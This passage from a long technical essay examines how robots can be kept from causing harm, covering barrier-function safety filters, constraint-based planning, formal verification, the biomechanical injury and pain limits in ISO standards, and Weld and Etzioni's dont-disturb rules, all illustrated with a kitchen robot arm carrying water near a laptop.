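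Kim argues that engineers often write down a plausible function, such as the distance to an obstacle, and cite the theorem about control barrier functions without checking that the motors can meet the condition. Kim calls such a function a candidate until someone has done this check. A theorem that assumed a safe controller exists would apply even to an object that starts at a wall, moving into it at the speed of light. Many published demonstrations also use models in which the robot can change speed instantly. If the obstacles stay still, such a robot can always stop in time, so even a crude rule prevents collisions, and a successful demonstration is weak evidence for the barrier function. *No Free Checker* similarly argues that filters in which a neural network approximates *h* need a separate verification step before the guarantee applies to them.

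People make the problem harder because they move, so *h* can fall even if the robot does nothing. The guarantee therefore requires an assumption about how fast a person can approach. Suppose the arm can move the cup along only one line, with the no-go zone 5 centimetres to the cup's left. A person's hand is 10 centimetres to its right and moving towards it at 0.5 metres per second. With *α* = 2, the gap between the cup and the hand may close at no more than 0.2 metres per second, so the cup has to move left at 0.3 metres per second or faster. But it may approach the no-go zone at no more than 0.1 metres per second. Even stopping would break the first condition. No command meets both, so the optimisation problem has no solution, and the mathematics doesn't determine which condition to relax.

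The safe set comes from outside the filter. Brunke and colleagues observe that existing safety filters assume somebody has already expressed the constraints in terms of the robot's own state, so in practice the constraints are mostly about geometry, such as avoiding collisions. If the recognition software misidentifies the laptop as a place mat, it supplies no zone and the filter lets the cup through. The filter also enforces a misplaced zone as reliably as a correct one, so if someone draws the zone around the sink, the filter will keep the water out of the sink.

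### Constraints and penalties

A controller can also discourage harm without forbidding it. A planner that penalizes carrying water over a laptop will still carry it over the laptop if the detour is long enough. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) formulates the alternative, forbidding harm, in a way that covers whole sequences of actions.

Their method chooses between policies. A policy, *π*, is a rule that gives an action for every state, and its value, *V*(*π*), is the total reward the machine can expect from following it. Let *C*(*π*) be the amount of rule-breaking to expect from the policy and *w* the weight of the penalty. A designer who relies on a penalty looks for the policy that will

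maximise *V*(*π*) − *wC*(*π*)

Svegliato and colleagues instead use a moral principle, *ρ*, which classifies each policy as acceptable or not, and look for the policy that will

maximise *V*(*π*) subject to *ρ*(*π*)

A constraint rules out every policy that breaks it, which can make the machine worse at its task. Svegliato and colleagues define the "price of morality" as the largest loss of value, over all possible states, from using the best acceptable policy instead of the best policy overall. If the kitchen arm takes 20 seconds to carry the cup around the laptop when it could have carried it over the laptop in 4, the loss for that trip is 16 seconds. If no policy is acceptable, they call the system unrealizable and advise the developer to rethink it.

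In a test of the method, a simulated car had to drive across a city. Forbidding the car to exceed the speed limit reduced the value of the task by 15% to 20%, depending on the route. Also forbidding it to drive at the speed limit among heavy pedestrian traffic increased the loss to between 21% and 28%. A third version gave the car a list of duties and a penalty for neglecting each one, with a limit on the total expected penalty. Raising that limit from 3 to 9 reduced the loss from 16–24% to 7–19%, but on one trip the car then sometimes drove too fast on the first road when few pedestrians were about. A constraint can therefore be an absolute ban or a limit on the expected penalty for bad behaviour, and an engineer who promises that a robot obeys a constraint should say which kind it is.

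Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven planning and robotics experts to program the car in two ways, by defining a constraint and by adjusting its rewards. Either way, the car had to commit certain minor violations at most once on average and never drive fast among heavy pedestrian traffic. All of the policies made with constraints met these requirements and were as fast as the requirements allowed. Most of those made by adjusting rewards either broke the rules too often or were needlessly slow, and the work took an average of 45 minutes, compared with 24 for constraints. Seven people is a small sample, and a requirement worded as "at most once" suits a constraint. Still, the result fits the arithmetic, because a programmer has to guess which penalty weight will produce the right behaviour but can write the requirement down directly as a constraint.

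One controller can use both soft and hard constraints. Ames and colleagues describe a filter that must keep the machine safe but may let it fall short on progress towards its goal, at a penalty. When the two conflict, the arm delays delivering the water in order to stay out of the zone.

In machine learning, engineers often penalise a robot during training by subtracting reward whenever it breaks a rule. Kim calls the result "safety-informed" at best, because penalties discourage unsafe actions but leave them available to the robot. In Kim's simulations of a robot moving through a crowd, rewards based on a barrier function improved the robot's behaviour but did not establish that it was safe. However, a hard constraint gives no guidance once the optimisation problem has no solution, while a planner with penalties can always rank the remaining options.

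### What a proof about the code establishes

A correct barrier function can still be implemented in faulty code. If one program reports distance in centimetres and the filter reads it as metres, a cup 0.3 metres from the zone appears to be 30 metres away, and the speed limit becomes 60 metres per second. Formal verification can rule out such mistakes by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. A safety filter's specification might require that the filter's command satisfy d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh* for every state and every request.

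Such proofs used to take too much work for almost any project. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core that controls all other programs). The proof for its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

The cost of formal verification has since dropped sharply. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A language model's mistakes matter less in proofs than elsewhere because, as Kleppmann had argued in *Prediction* (2025), a small checking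 program, itself proved correct, rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again.

The seL4 proof covers what the kernel does, whereas most of the new proofs show only that a test program built from a library will not crash on inputs of up to 64 megabytes, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That specification was easy to obtain because almost everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash, and software could generate the details from existing tests. OpenNET also reports a more ambitious proof that the data-compression code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, a standard engineers had published long before.

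No such standard exists for a robot's ethical rules. The journalist Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone must specify how a program should behave before an AI system can verify it. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, likewise find in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that making proofs easier to produce has moved the bottleneck to specifications and models.

AI can help with specifications too. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how AI agents drafted specifications for the encryption code in the messaging app Signal, and people reviewed the parts the agents flagged. But the purpose of that code was already well defined. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which stating the rules helped a model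 find errors. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 software containing 21 known errors, each of which broke a rule the software was meant to follow. Using informal correctness proofs, the model found 8 of the errors when it had to infer the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied them. In the kitchen, the rule about the laptop can't be inferred from the code, because it depends on what the people there care about.

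A proof about a program also leaves out the software it runs on and its physical surroundings. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes tested a verified data-compression program and found a memory error in the runtime, the software that supports the program as it runs. For a robot, the proof also leaves out the sensors, the motors and the room. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a robot that inspects nuclear sites and has a separate, formally verified function that stops it when it gets too close to an obstacle. The guarantee applies mainly to the decisions inside that function, not to the whole robot. If the sensor misses a glass door, the robot can hit it even when the function makes the correct decision for the distance it receives.

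An engineer could therefore expect to prove, with reasonable effort, that the kitchen arm's filter always enforces d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*. The proof would be equally valid for a badly chosen *h*, so someone still has to specify what counts as harm. Engineers have come closest to doing this for bodily injury, where they can measure force and pressure and set numerical limits.

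## Harm defined as bodily injury

In machine safety, harm means physical injury or damage to health, as Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*. This definition is the easiest to use in the lowest control layer, close to the motors. How badly a blow injures someone depends mainly on the object's mass, speed and shape, and on which part of the body it hits. The lowest layer can calculate the mass and speed from the state of the joints, and an engineer can enter the shape in advance, but the layer doesn't know which body part will be hit. In 2012 Sami Haddadin, a roboticist then at the German Aerospace Center, and his colleagues built a controller on this basis, and it remains the clearest success of harm-avoidance in the lowest layer.

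### Injury tests on pig tissue

Haddadin and colleagues, in *On making robots understand safety* (2012), first tested which impacts injure soft tissue. In more than 267 tests, they dropped weights onto abdominal tissue from pigs, varying the mass, the speed and the shape of the striking surface. They graded the damage with a medical classification of injuries. The worst injury they would allow was a bruise without broken skin.

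From the results they drew safety curves, which give the highest permitted speed for each mass. Each shape has its own curve. The one for a large sphere, which resembles a rounded robot part, is a straight line:

*v* = 4.7 − 0.3431*m*

Here *v* is the speed in metres per second and *m* is the mass in kilograms. The controller also keeps the limit between 0.1 and 4.5 metres per second, even when the line gives a value outside that range.

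| Mass | Speed on the fitted line | Speed limit | Energy of motion at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg | 4.53 m/s | 4.5 m/s | 5.1 J |
| 4 kg | 3.33 m/s | 3.33 m/s | 22 J |
| 10 kg | 1.27 m/s | 1.27 m/s | 8.1 J |
| 13 kg | 0.24 m/s | 0.24 m/s | 0.4 J |
| 15 kg | −0.45 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.08 J |

Above about 13.4 kilograms, the fitted line gives a speed limit below 0.1 metres per second, so the 0.1 floor applies instead. Without the floor, the arm could not move at all above 13.7 kilograms. The floor is probably harmless in a free collision, since 15 kilograms at that speed carries less than a tenth of a joule, but it is still a decision to let the arm keep working where the fitted line would stop it.

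The last column suggests that the line summarises a set of tests and is not a law of injury. The line permits more than 50 times as much energy at 4 kilograms as at 13, and there is no obvious reason for tissue to be so much more sensitive to heavy objects. The line is probably too cautious for heavy masses.

### The speed-limiting algorithm

The mass in the formula is not the weight of the arm. Someone who pushes a door near its hinges feels a much heavier door than someone who pushes at the handle. In the same way, a person struck by a robot feels only part of the arm's mass, and how much depends on the arm's posture, the point that hits them and the direction of the blow. Engineers call this the reflected mass. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, give the formula

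*m* = 1 / (*u*ᵀ *J M*⁻¹ *J*ᵀ *u*)

where *u* is the direction of the blow, *M* is a matrix that describes the inertia of the joints, and *J* is a matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the chosen point. The software can work out *M* and *J* from the joint angles and a model of the arm. If the arm picks up a heavy pan that the model leaves out, the reflected mass will be wrong.

Haddadin and colleagues' controller repeats four steps 1,000 times a second:

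1. Calculate the reflected mass at each monitored point on the arm.
2. Look up the maximum speed for that mass on the curve for the point's shape.
3. Work out how far the motion would have to slow down to bring the point within its limit.
4. Slow the whole arm by the strictest of these results.

Suppose the kitchen arm's hand has a reflected mass of 4 kilograms and is about to move at 2.0 metres per second, while its elbow has a reflected mass of 10 kilograms and is about to move at 1.6. The hand would be well under its limit of 3.3, but the elbow would exceed its limit of 1.3, so it has to slow to about 80% of the requested speed. The controller slows the whole arm in the same proportion, and the hand moves at 1.6 metres per second.

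The limit has to act before contact. Vorndamme, Melone, Haddadin and colleagues explain in *Safe Robot Reflexes* that the first phase of a collision ends too quickly for the control system to reduce the force. A lighter arm or soft padding can help in that phase, but software can help only by slowing the arm beforehand.

The algorithm also needs no camera if it treats every point on the arm as if it could hit someone at any moment. This avoids the problem with all the ethical architectures, which relied on other software to recognise what was in the room. The arm will not exceed the speed limit, even if the planner commands a higher speed.

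### From pain tests to an international standard

The engineers who wrote the safety standards for industrial robots started from pain instead. A project by German accident insurers and the University of Mainz produced most of the data. According to Zanella and colleagues, the researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), of the Italian workers' compensation authority Inail, add in *New standards for industrial robots* that the test device had a flat metal face of 1.4 square centimetres with rounded edges.

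In 2016 ISO used these results to set limits for each region of the body in its specification ISO/TS 15066. Tissue tolerates a brief load better than a sustained one, so the force limits for contacts shorter than half a second are at least twice as high, except on the skull, forehead and face.

A limit on force is not yet a limit on speed. To get from one to the other, the specification treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot is one mass, the struck body part is the other, and the spring represents the soft tissue. As the spring compresses, the body part speeds up and the robot slows down, until both move at the same speed. At that moment the compression and the force are at their greatest. Zanella and colleagues show that the force stays within the limit *F* if

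½ · (*m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)) · *v*² ≤ *F*² / (2*k*)

where *m*ᵣ is the robot's reflected mass, *m*ₕ the effective mass of the body part, *v* the speed at which they meet and *k* the stiffness of the tissue. The left side is the energy that goes into the tissue, and the right side is the most the tissue can store before the force becomes painful.

For a hand in a brief collision, the right side is 0.49 joules, and the standard gives a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. If the kitchen arm has a reflected mass of 4 kilograms, it may hit the person's hand at up to 1.4 metres per second, assuming the hand is free to move away. If the arm presses the hand against the counter, the hand can't recoil and all the arm's energy goes into the tissue. The lower force limit for sustained contact also applies, which cuts the permitted energy to a quarter. Together, these reduce the safe speed to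 0.25 metres per second.

Zanella and colleagues criticise the specification for lowering the force limit for trapped body parts while keeping the formula for a body part that can recoil. In the example, this would allow a speed of 0.69 metres per second, almost three times what their own analysis permits. They find the largest discrepancies for the neck, arms and hands.

Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits have since gone unchanged into Annex M of ISO's *Robotics* (ISO 10218-2:2025). The annex is informative, meaning it gives guidance but contains no requirements of its own. The companion standard for the robots themselves, ISO 10218-1:2025, introduced a class of low-risk robots that draws on the same data. As Ferraro and colleagues explain, a Class I robot has at most 10 kilograms of moving parts, cannot exceed 250 millimetres per second and cannot press with more than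 50 newtons, a force below the onset of pain everywhere the Mainz researchers tested. These must be the physical limits of the machine, so a stronger robot held to the same values by software does not qualify.

That rule is relevant to the whole proposal. Under it, weak motors earn more credit than any program, however low in the control system, because reprogramming cannot make a weak motor strong.

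*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot whose recorded motions engineers checked against energy limits of 0.49 joules for the hand, 1.30 to 1.50 for the arm and 1.60 for the torso. The check required only an upper bound on the robot's energy, so it did not depend on how the learned controller arrived at its commands.

DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page by the German accident insurers' association, describes later impact tests with blunt and semi-sharp objects. Researchers can use these measurements to check the earlier estimates for brief contacts. DGUV has sent the results to the standards committees. DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, an entry by the German standards body, lists an ISO project on biomechanical thresholds and data. The project began in June 2025 and will replace part of the 2016 specification.

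### The choice between pain and injury

Haddadin and colleagues accepted a bruise, while the standard tries to prevent even pain, and this difference greatly affects how fast a robot can work. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, using the standard's estimate of its reflected mass, 5.5 kilograms. Their figures give a limit of about 1.0 metre per second for a brief blow to the abdomen. The large-sphere curve, which also comes from abdominal tissue, allows 2.8 metres per second at the same mass. The choice between preventing pain and preventing injury probably accounts for much of the gap, but part of it may be due to contact area, because the standard's force limits assume a small one and a large sphere spreads the load.

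Pain and injury each have practical advantages as the basis for a limit. Researchers can measure the onset of pain in living volunteers, which they can't do with injuries. Pain also begins before mild injury does, so a limit based on pain leaves a safety margin. People differ, though, in what they call painful. Injury thresholds vary less, but they come mainly from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which Zanella and colleagues consider poor guides to the mild injuries that a light robot would cause.

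The measurements cannot settle which limit to use. Different people have made that choice at different times, and they have not agreed.

| Who chose | Worst contact allowed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Haddadin and colleagues, 2012 | A bruise without broken skin | Pig abdominal tissue |
| German accident insurers | Onset of pain, or swelling and a minor bruise, depending on the collision risk | Published injury data, then the Mainz volunteers |
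| ISO's robotics committee, 2016 and 2025 | Onset of pain | The Mainz volunteers and earlier recommendations |
| ISO's machinery committee, 2025 draft | No pain, or pain and perhaps a minor bruise at most once a day | Published studies, including pain tests |

The machinery committee's draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), is the most explicit about the trade-off. It limits a brief contact that can happen any number of times to 0.18 joules per square centimetre and 44 newtons. If the same person can experience the contact only once a day, the limits rise to 1.0 joule per square centimetre and 120 newtons. The higher limits express an ethical judgement, presented as numbers in a table, that a worker may reasonably put up with one small bruise a day. After a vote in 2025, ISO sent the draft back to the committee.

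The people at risk could have a say in the robot standard. ISO notes that employers and trade unions, as well as manufacturers and regulators, could take part in drafting it. Nobody has held a comparable discussion with the person reaching for the salt, who may not own the robot.

### The price of not knowing whom the arm will hit

The limit is much higher for the chest than for the face, but the lowest layer has no information about which of them is in the way. Without any tracking of people, the controller has to apply the face limit to every collision. Zanella and colleagues calculated that the Panda may hit a chest at 1.5 metres per second on average, but a face at only 0.22, when the controller has an exact reflected mass and the person can recoil. With the standard's rougher estimate of the reflected mass, the face limit drops to 0.15 metres per second, and to 0.10 if the arm could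 also trap the person against something. At 0.10 metres per second, the kitchen arm needs ten seconds to move the cup one metre.

A robot that can recognise body parts and detect when nobody can become trapped could therefore move more than ten times as fast in many situations. That gives the owner a strong reason to connect the speed limit to the cameras, but an error in the camera software can then raise the limit when a face is in the way. A cautious limit that doesn't depend on the cameras avoids this risk but keeps the robot slow. Zanella and colleagues observe that most industrial installations use the cautious limit, partly because the tracking technology is immature and partly because smaller companies prefer simpler systems.

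Engineers can also arrange the workspace to make some collisions unlikely. The factory robot in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* keeps its gripper between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, above workers' legs and below their heads. The same range would be a poor choice for a kitchen, because a six-year-old's head is at about that height.

### Edges and crushing

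In their 2012 experiments, Haddadin and colleagues tested only one part of the body, in dead animals. They did not measure injuries to other regions, such as the hands or face, and dead tissue cannot swell or bleed as living tissue does. They also did not produce curves for corners or for the back of the robot's tool. The pain limits have similar gaps, since tests with a round-edged plunger give little indication of the effects of a sharp one.

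Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), a group that again includes Haddadin, have begun to fill the gap for hands. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* describes their 1,080 tests on pigs' front paws, which they used as substitutes for human hands and fingers. They mounted each paw on a pendulum weighted like a human forearm or whole arm, so that it could swing back when hit. A second pendulum, representing the robot, struck the paw at an angle with a wedge, an edge or a 1.6-millimetre metal sheet, at 1.0 to 2.0 metres per second.

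The tests left 409 imprints, 107 cuts, 50 abrasions and 7 tendon injuries. For collisions with a whole arm, the group saw no cuts or abrasions below 2.68 joules with the wedge, 1.10 joules with the sheet and 0.78 joules with the edge. The figure for the edge is uncertain because some cuts occurred even at the gentlest settings, so the true threshold may be lower. The group also found that head-on impacts in earlier tests had caused injuries at less than half the energy of glancing blows.

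Suppose the kitchen arm is holding a thin metal tray by one end and its reflected mass is still 4 kilograms. If the tray's edge behaves like the one in the tests, 0.78 joules corresponds to 0.62 metres per second for a glancing blow, and the limit for a head-on blow would be below 0.44 metres per second. Under the large-sphere curve, the same arm could move at 3.3 metres per second. The controller therefore needs data on what the gripper is holding to select the right curve.

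Speed limits also do little to prevent crushing. Vorndamme and colleagues point out that most real injuries from robots, and especially deaths, happen after the first impact, when the machine keeps pushing. This phase develops more slowly than the impact, so a robot can respond to it. The usual response, and the only one in the standards, is an emergency stop. But an arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a counter will keep the hand trapped.

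Their alternative is a set of reflexes, such as backing away or going limp, that run in the fast control loop and take over when the robot detects a collision. Engineers test each reflex beforehand in the situations where the robot might use it, and the robot selects one according to the circumstances. Going limp frees a trapped hand, for instance, but would let a full cup tip over. The reflexes fit in the lowest layer, but the information needed to choose among them comes from a separate program that tracks the robot's surroundings.

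### People and harms outside the limits

The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, and the standards mostly protect healthy adults at work. Besides household products, ISO excludes medical and healthcare uses, robots that lift or carry people, and any place open to the public or to adults who are not working there. The draft on machinery does cover machines for consumers, but it too is limited to adults, and it excludes any contact above the shoulders. So neither document gives a figure for a robot arm bumping a toddler's head or a 90-year-old's thin skin.

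Companies are nevertheless preparing to sell robots for use around such people. Pagliarani and colleagues name Tesla, Figure, Sunday Robotics and 1X among those developing robots for homes and other everyday settings. They propose a simple measure of safety for any contact,

*ρ* = 1 − *F* / *F*ₘₐₓ

which is positive as long as the contact force *F* stays below the maximum *F*ₘₐₓ for that person and situation. The difficulty lies in finding *F*ₘₐₓ. They give the example of a robot working near a premature baby's head or airway, which would require evidence about that particular vulnerability, and they treat the testing of limits across different users as work still to be done. Until then, a controller can guarantee that *ρ* stays positive only relative to somebody's estimate of what the person can bear.

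Humanoid robots add the danger of falls. A humanoid that topples onto someone brings down much more than the reflected mass of its hand, and cutting power to its legs may cause the fall. The robot can also knock a person over with a push too gentle to hurt. ISO's draft leaves out injuries from a fall after the contact, and the 2025 robot standard does not cover the hazards of robots that travel on mobile platforms. The speed curves describe only the blow, so they do not account for what happens to the person afterwards.

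Other injuries involve no blow. Pagliarani and colleagues list heat, electricity and chemicals among the hazards that need separate criteria. If the kitchen arm tips a cup of tea over the person's forearm, the tea may scald them badly even though the contact force is zero and every joint stays below its speed limit. A limit on the tilt of the hand would prevent some of these accidents, but someone would have to add it as a separate rule. A fast approach can also startle a person into dropping a hot pan, even if the robot never touches them.

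Limits on force and speed never require a robot to act. Zanella and colleagues remark that a robot could meet the standards by staying switched off. An arm that stands still while a cloth catches fire on the stove stays within every limit, although its inaction would violate Asimov's First Law.

The definition also excludes water damage to the laptop. The arm can carry the cup slowly, with its rounded side outwards and no person within reach, and still spill water on the laptop and ruin it. Tests on pig tissue could not have produced a limit to prevent this, because the damage is to an object, not a body.

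## Harm defined as a forbidden change to the world

An engineer can protect the laptop by listing the changes that a robot must not make. Weld and Etzioni worked out a way to do this in 1994, in the same paper that objected to safety through reactive behaviours. They wanted a version of Asimov's First Law that planning software could apply. In two of their examples, a machine reaches its goal but does harm through other changes it makes. A construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent that has to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable documents without backing them up.

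The planner keeps a list of facts about the world, such as "the cup is at the sink". For each action, it also lists what must be true beforehand and which facts the action changes. It searches for a series of actions that makes the goal true. Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of rule, and a check that runs whenever the planner considers a new action. The check therefore belongs to the layers that choose tasks and actions, well above the motor commands.

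### Safety rules and tidiness rules

A dont-disturb rule forbids the agent to make a listed condition newly false. Let *W*₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and *W*₁ to *Wₙ* the states after each of the plan's *n* actions. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if

*C* holds in *W*₀ → *C* holds in every state from *W*₁ to *Wₙ*

This applies separately to each object that *C* could describe. If *C* is "the file is private", the agent must keep every private file private, but it doesn't have to protect a file that anyone could already read.

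A restore rule lets the agent break the condition along the way, as long as it puts things right by the end. A plan satisfies restore(*C*) if

*C* holds in *W*₀ → *C* holds in *Wₙ*, or the goal itself requires *C* to be false

Under such rules a software agent would recompress the files it had opened, and a kitchen robot would close drawers and put utensils back.

Weld and Etzioni rank safety rules above orders and tidiness rules below them. A dont-disturb rule makes the agent refuse an order to free disk space if the only way to do it is to delete valuable documents. But if the only way to carry out an order leaves a file uncompressed, the agent carries it out anyway. Somebody still has to decide which conditions are matters of safety, since an open drawer is just untidy in most kitchens but can be dangerous in one with a toddler.

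To apply restore rules, the planner first works out how to obey the order, ignoring tidiness, then adds clean-up goals and abandons any that it cannot achieve. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that the first step may pick an action that leaves a permanent mess when a tidier action would have worked. They had not met this problem in the cases they investigated, and they argued that a short series of actions will clean up most messes in a kitchen. That is true of crumbs on a counter but not of water inside a laptop, so the laptop needs a dont-disturb rule.

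### Four repairs to a plan

Weld and Etzioni's rule for the documents is dont-disturb(on-tape(*f*) ∨ exists(*f*)), in slightly simplified notation. For every file *f*, it must stay true that the file is on a backup tape or still exists on the disk.

Suppose the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex. It compares the effect of the action with the rule and calculates when the two would conflict, which in this case is whenever paper.tex is not on tape. It then has four possible repairs:

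1. **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the planner can add the action without further steps. This fails here because paper.tex exists at the start.
2. **Confront.** Some actions have a harmful effect only under a certain condition, so the planner can add the action along with a subgoal of making that condition false. This also fails, because deletion always removes the file.
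3. **Evade.** The planner can add a subgoal that keeps the rule satisfied in another way. Copying paper.tex to tape achieves this.
4. **Refuse.** The planner can leave the action out and look for another way to reach the goal, such as deleting a file that already has a backup.

Each comparison is quick, because the work grows only with the number of effects and the length of the rule. The overall influence on planning is harder to predict. Ruling out actions can shorten the search, but it can also force the planner to look much further for a safe plan, or to search forever.

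### A rule for the laptop

The obvious rule for the kitchen arm is dont-disturb(dry(laptop)), but it would not keep the cup away from the laptop. In a typical description, carrying a cup changes the cup's position and nothing else. The planner would therefore predict a dry laptop whichever route it chose. The engineer has to forbid the risky position instead of the damage:

dont-disturb(¬over(*x*, *y*) ∨ ¬can-spill(*x*) ∨ ¬electronic(*y*))

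For every pair of objects *x* and *y*, at least one of these must stay true: *x* is not over *y*, *x* cannot spill, or *y* is not electronic.

Even this rule can miss the danger, because the planner checks the world only after each action ends. If "carry the cup from the sink to the table" is one action, the cup is never over the laptop in any state that the planner checks. The engineer has to split the journey into shorter actions. A safety filter that checks the cup's position 1,000 times a second leaves a much smaller gap between checks, though it depends on other software to locate the laptop.

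Suppose the next movement would end with the cup over the laptop. The same four repairs are available in principle, and each requires different facts.

| Repair | In the kitchen | What the planner must know |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Not possible, because the cup was not over the laptop at the start | Where both objects were at the start |
| Confront | Move the laptop first, so that the movement no longer takes the cup over it | That the laptop lies under this part of the route, and that the arm can move it |
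| Evade | Put a lid on the cup | That the cup contains water, and that a lid would keep it in |
| Refuse | Find another route, or decline to bring the water | Which other routes exist |

Developers of working robots have used blunter rules. *AutoRT* (2024), which describes a system that directs robots with large AI models, includes a rule against interacting with electrical objects such as a computer or tablet. A robot needs far less information to apply this rule. But the rule would stop the kitchen arm from moving the laptop out of danger, and it might let the arm carry water over the laptop, since the arm would never touch it.

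### Comparison with the starting state

Ordinary rules can contradict each other. For example, a robot can't obey both "keep the laptop's lid open" and "keep the laptop's lid closed". But it can obey both dont-disturb(open(lid)) and dont-disturb(closed(lid)) by leaving the lid as it is, because only one of the conditions holds at the start.

The same reasoning covers any number of dont-disturb rules. If nothing else changes the world, a robot that does nothing keeps it in its starting state, which breaks none of them, so the rules are consistent. Weld and Etzioni point out that consistency is undecidable for standard rules about behaviour, meaning that no program can determine in every case whether a set of rules is consistent. Guaranteed consistency would be useful in a home where the manufacturer, the owner and a guest might all add rules. But the robot may still be unable to do its job,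 because with enough rules the only permitted plan may be to do nothing.

*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz et al., 2022) studied a stricter kind of rule, under which a forbidden condition must be false throughout the plan. If the cup began on a shelf above the laptop, no plan could satisfy such a rule, not even a plan to take the cup away. A dont-disturb rule would allow that plan because it does not apply to a condition that was false at the start, but it would also let the arm put the cup back later. For the same reason, if the laptop already had a few drops of water on it, dont-disturb(dry(laptop)) would let the arm pour a whole cup over it.

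Neither kind of rule would make the arm wipe up those drops. Weld and Etzioni intended this, since they did not want an agent to clean up after everyone else. But their starting state is the world as it is when the agent receives a command, so with each new command, the agent's own earlier mess becomes part of what it has to preserve.

Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, argue that safety obligations must carry over from one task to the next. In one example, a robot wipes up paint and is rinsing the cloth when somebody interrupts it. Later, it is asked to wipe a light-coloured chair. If the planner took its starting state from the second request, it would treat the dirty cloth as an ordinary fact about the world. Tsai and colleagues would keep a restriction on the cloth until the robot had evidence that the cloth was clean.

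The comparison is also misleading when something other than the robot changes the world. If the person takes the salt to the table, restore(on-shelf(salt)) could make the arm put it back while the person is still using it. And if the person slides the laptop under a cup that the arm is holding in place, the laptop rule's condition becomes false even though the arm has not moved. Doing nothing then no longer satisfies every rule, so the argument for consistency fails too.

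### The assumptions in a real kitchen

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that it is the only cause of change, and that its actions have completely predictable effects. They listed the first two among the assumptions that later work would have to weaken.

A robot cannot see everything in a kitchen. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, explain that a classical planner treats any fact missing from its list as false. If a newspaper covers the laptop, the planner has no record of anything electronic there, so it permits the route. Tsai and colleagues recommend treating unresolved facts as unknown rather than safe, so the robot would look from another angle or ask the owner. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026) tests planners on seven household tasks in which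 the target objects may be missing, swapped for substitutes or shut inside cupboards. It measures success and efficiency, so a robot could score well while knocking things over in its search.

The person reaching for the salt breaks the assumption that only the arm causes change. Many tests of modern robots make a similar assumption. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) notes that most benchmarks measure success under conditions fixed at the start. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead compares pairs of runs in which the robot's actions are identical until the world changes in one of them.

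The assumption that effects are predictable may be the hardest to satisfy, because Weld and Etzioni's method requires each action's description to list every fact the action changes. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. Moving the lamp would pull the pitcher off the table, even though the robot's arm never touches it. An engineer would not normally list a falling pitcher among the effects of moving a lamp. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein call such incomplete models inevitable in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022).

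A planner can also represent the water but mispredict how it will move. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Franka arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds. The water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled because the controller did not model the liquid. When the controller modeled the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees.

Two later approaches relax this assumption. Pynadath and Tambe replied to Weld and Etzioni in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2002). They used Markov decision processes, which assign a probability to each possible outcome of an action. They added four types of constraint that forbid or require certain behaviours, and proved that their algorithm obeys them. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, assume that household robots will sometimes fail without warning. For each position along a path, they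 multiply the probability that a failure would harm a nearby person or object by the severity of that harm. A planner could use this penalty to keep the cup away from the laptop even when its model predicted no spill, but it could still take the cup near the laptop if the detour were long enough. Nguyen and colleagues prefer this to no-go zones, which they think restrict a robot's movement too much.

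### How many eggs to break

A robot cannot carry out some orders without using something up. Weld and Etzioni give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs, though it is unclear how many. A dont-disturb rule for intact eggs would forbid omelettes altogether. A restore rule would allow them, but it might not protect the other eggs in the box, because the planner abandons any clean-up goal it cannot achieve and no action can mend an egg.

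Weld and Etzioni suggested a third kind of rule, min-consume, which would require the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible while achieving its goal. They left it as an open problem because no single action breaks such a rule. Using a third egg is wasteful only if two would have been enough, so the planner may have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least. They had rejected utility functions, which score how good each outcome is, partly because finding the best plan can require this much computation.

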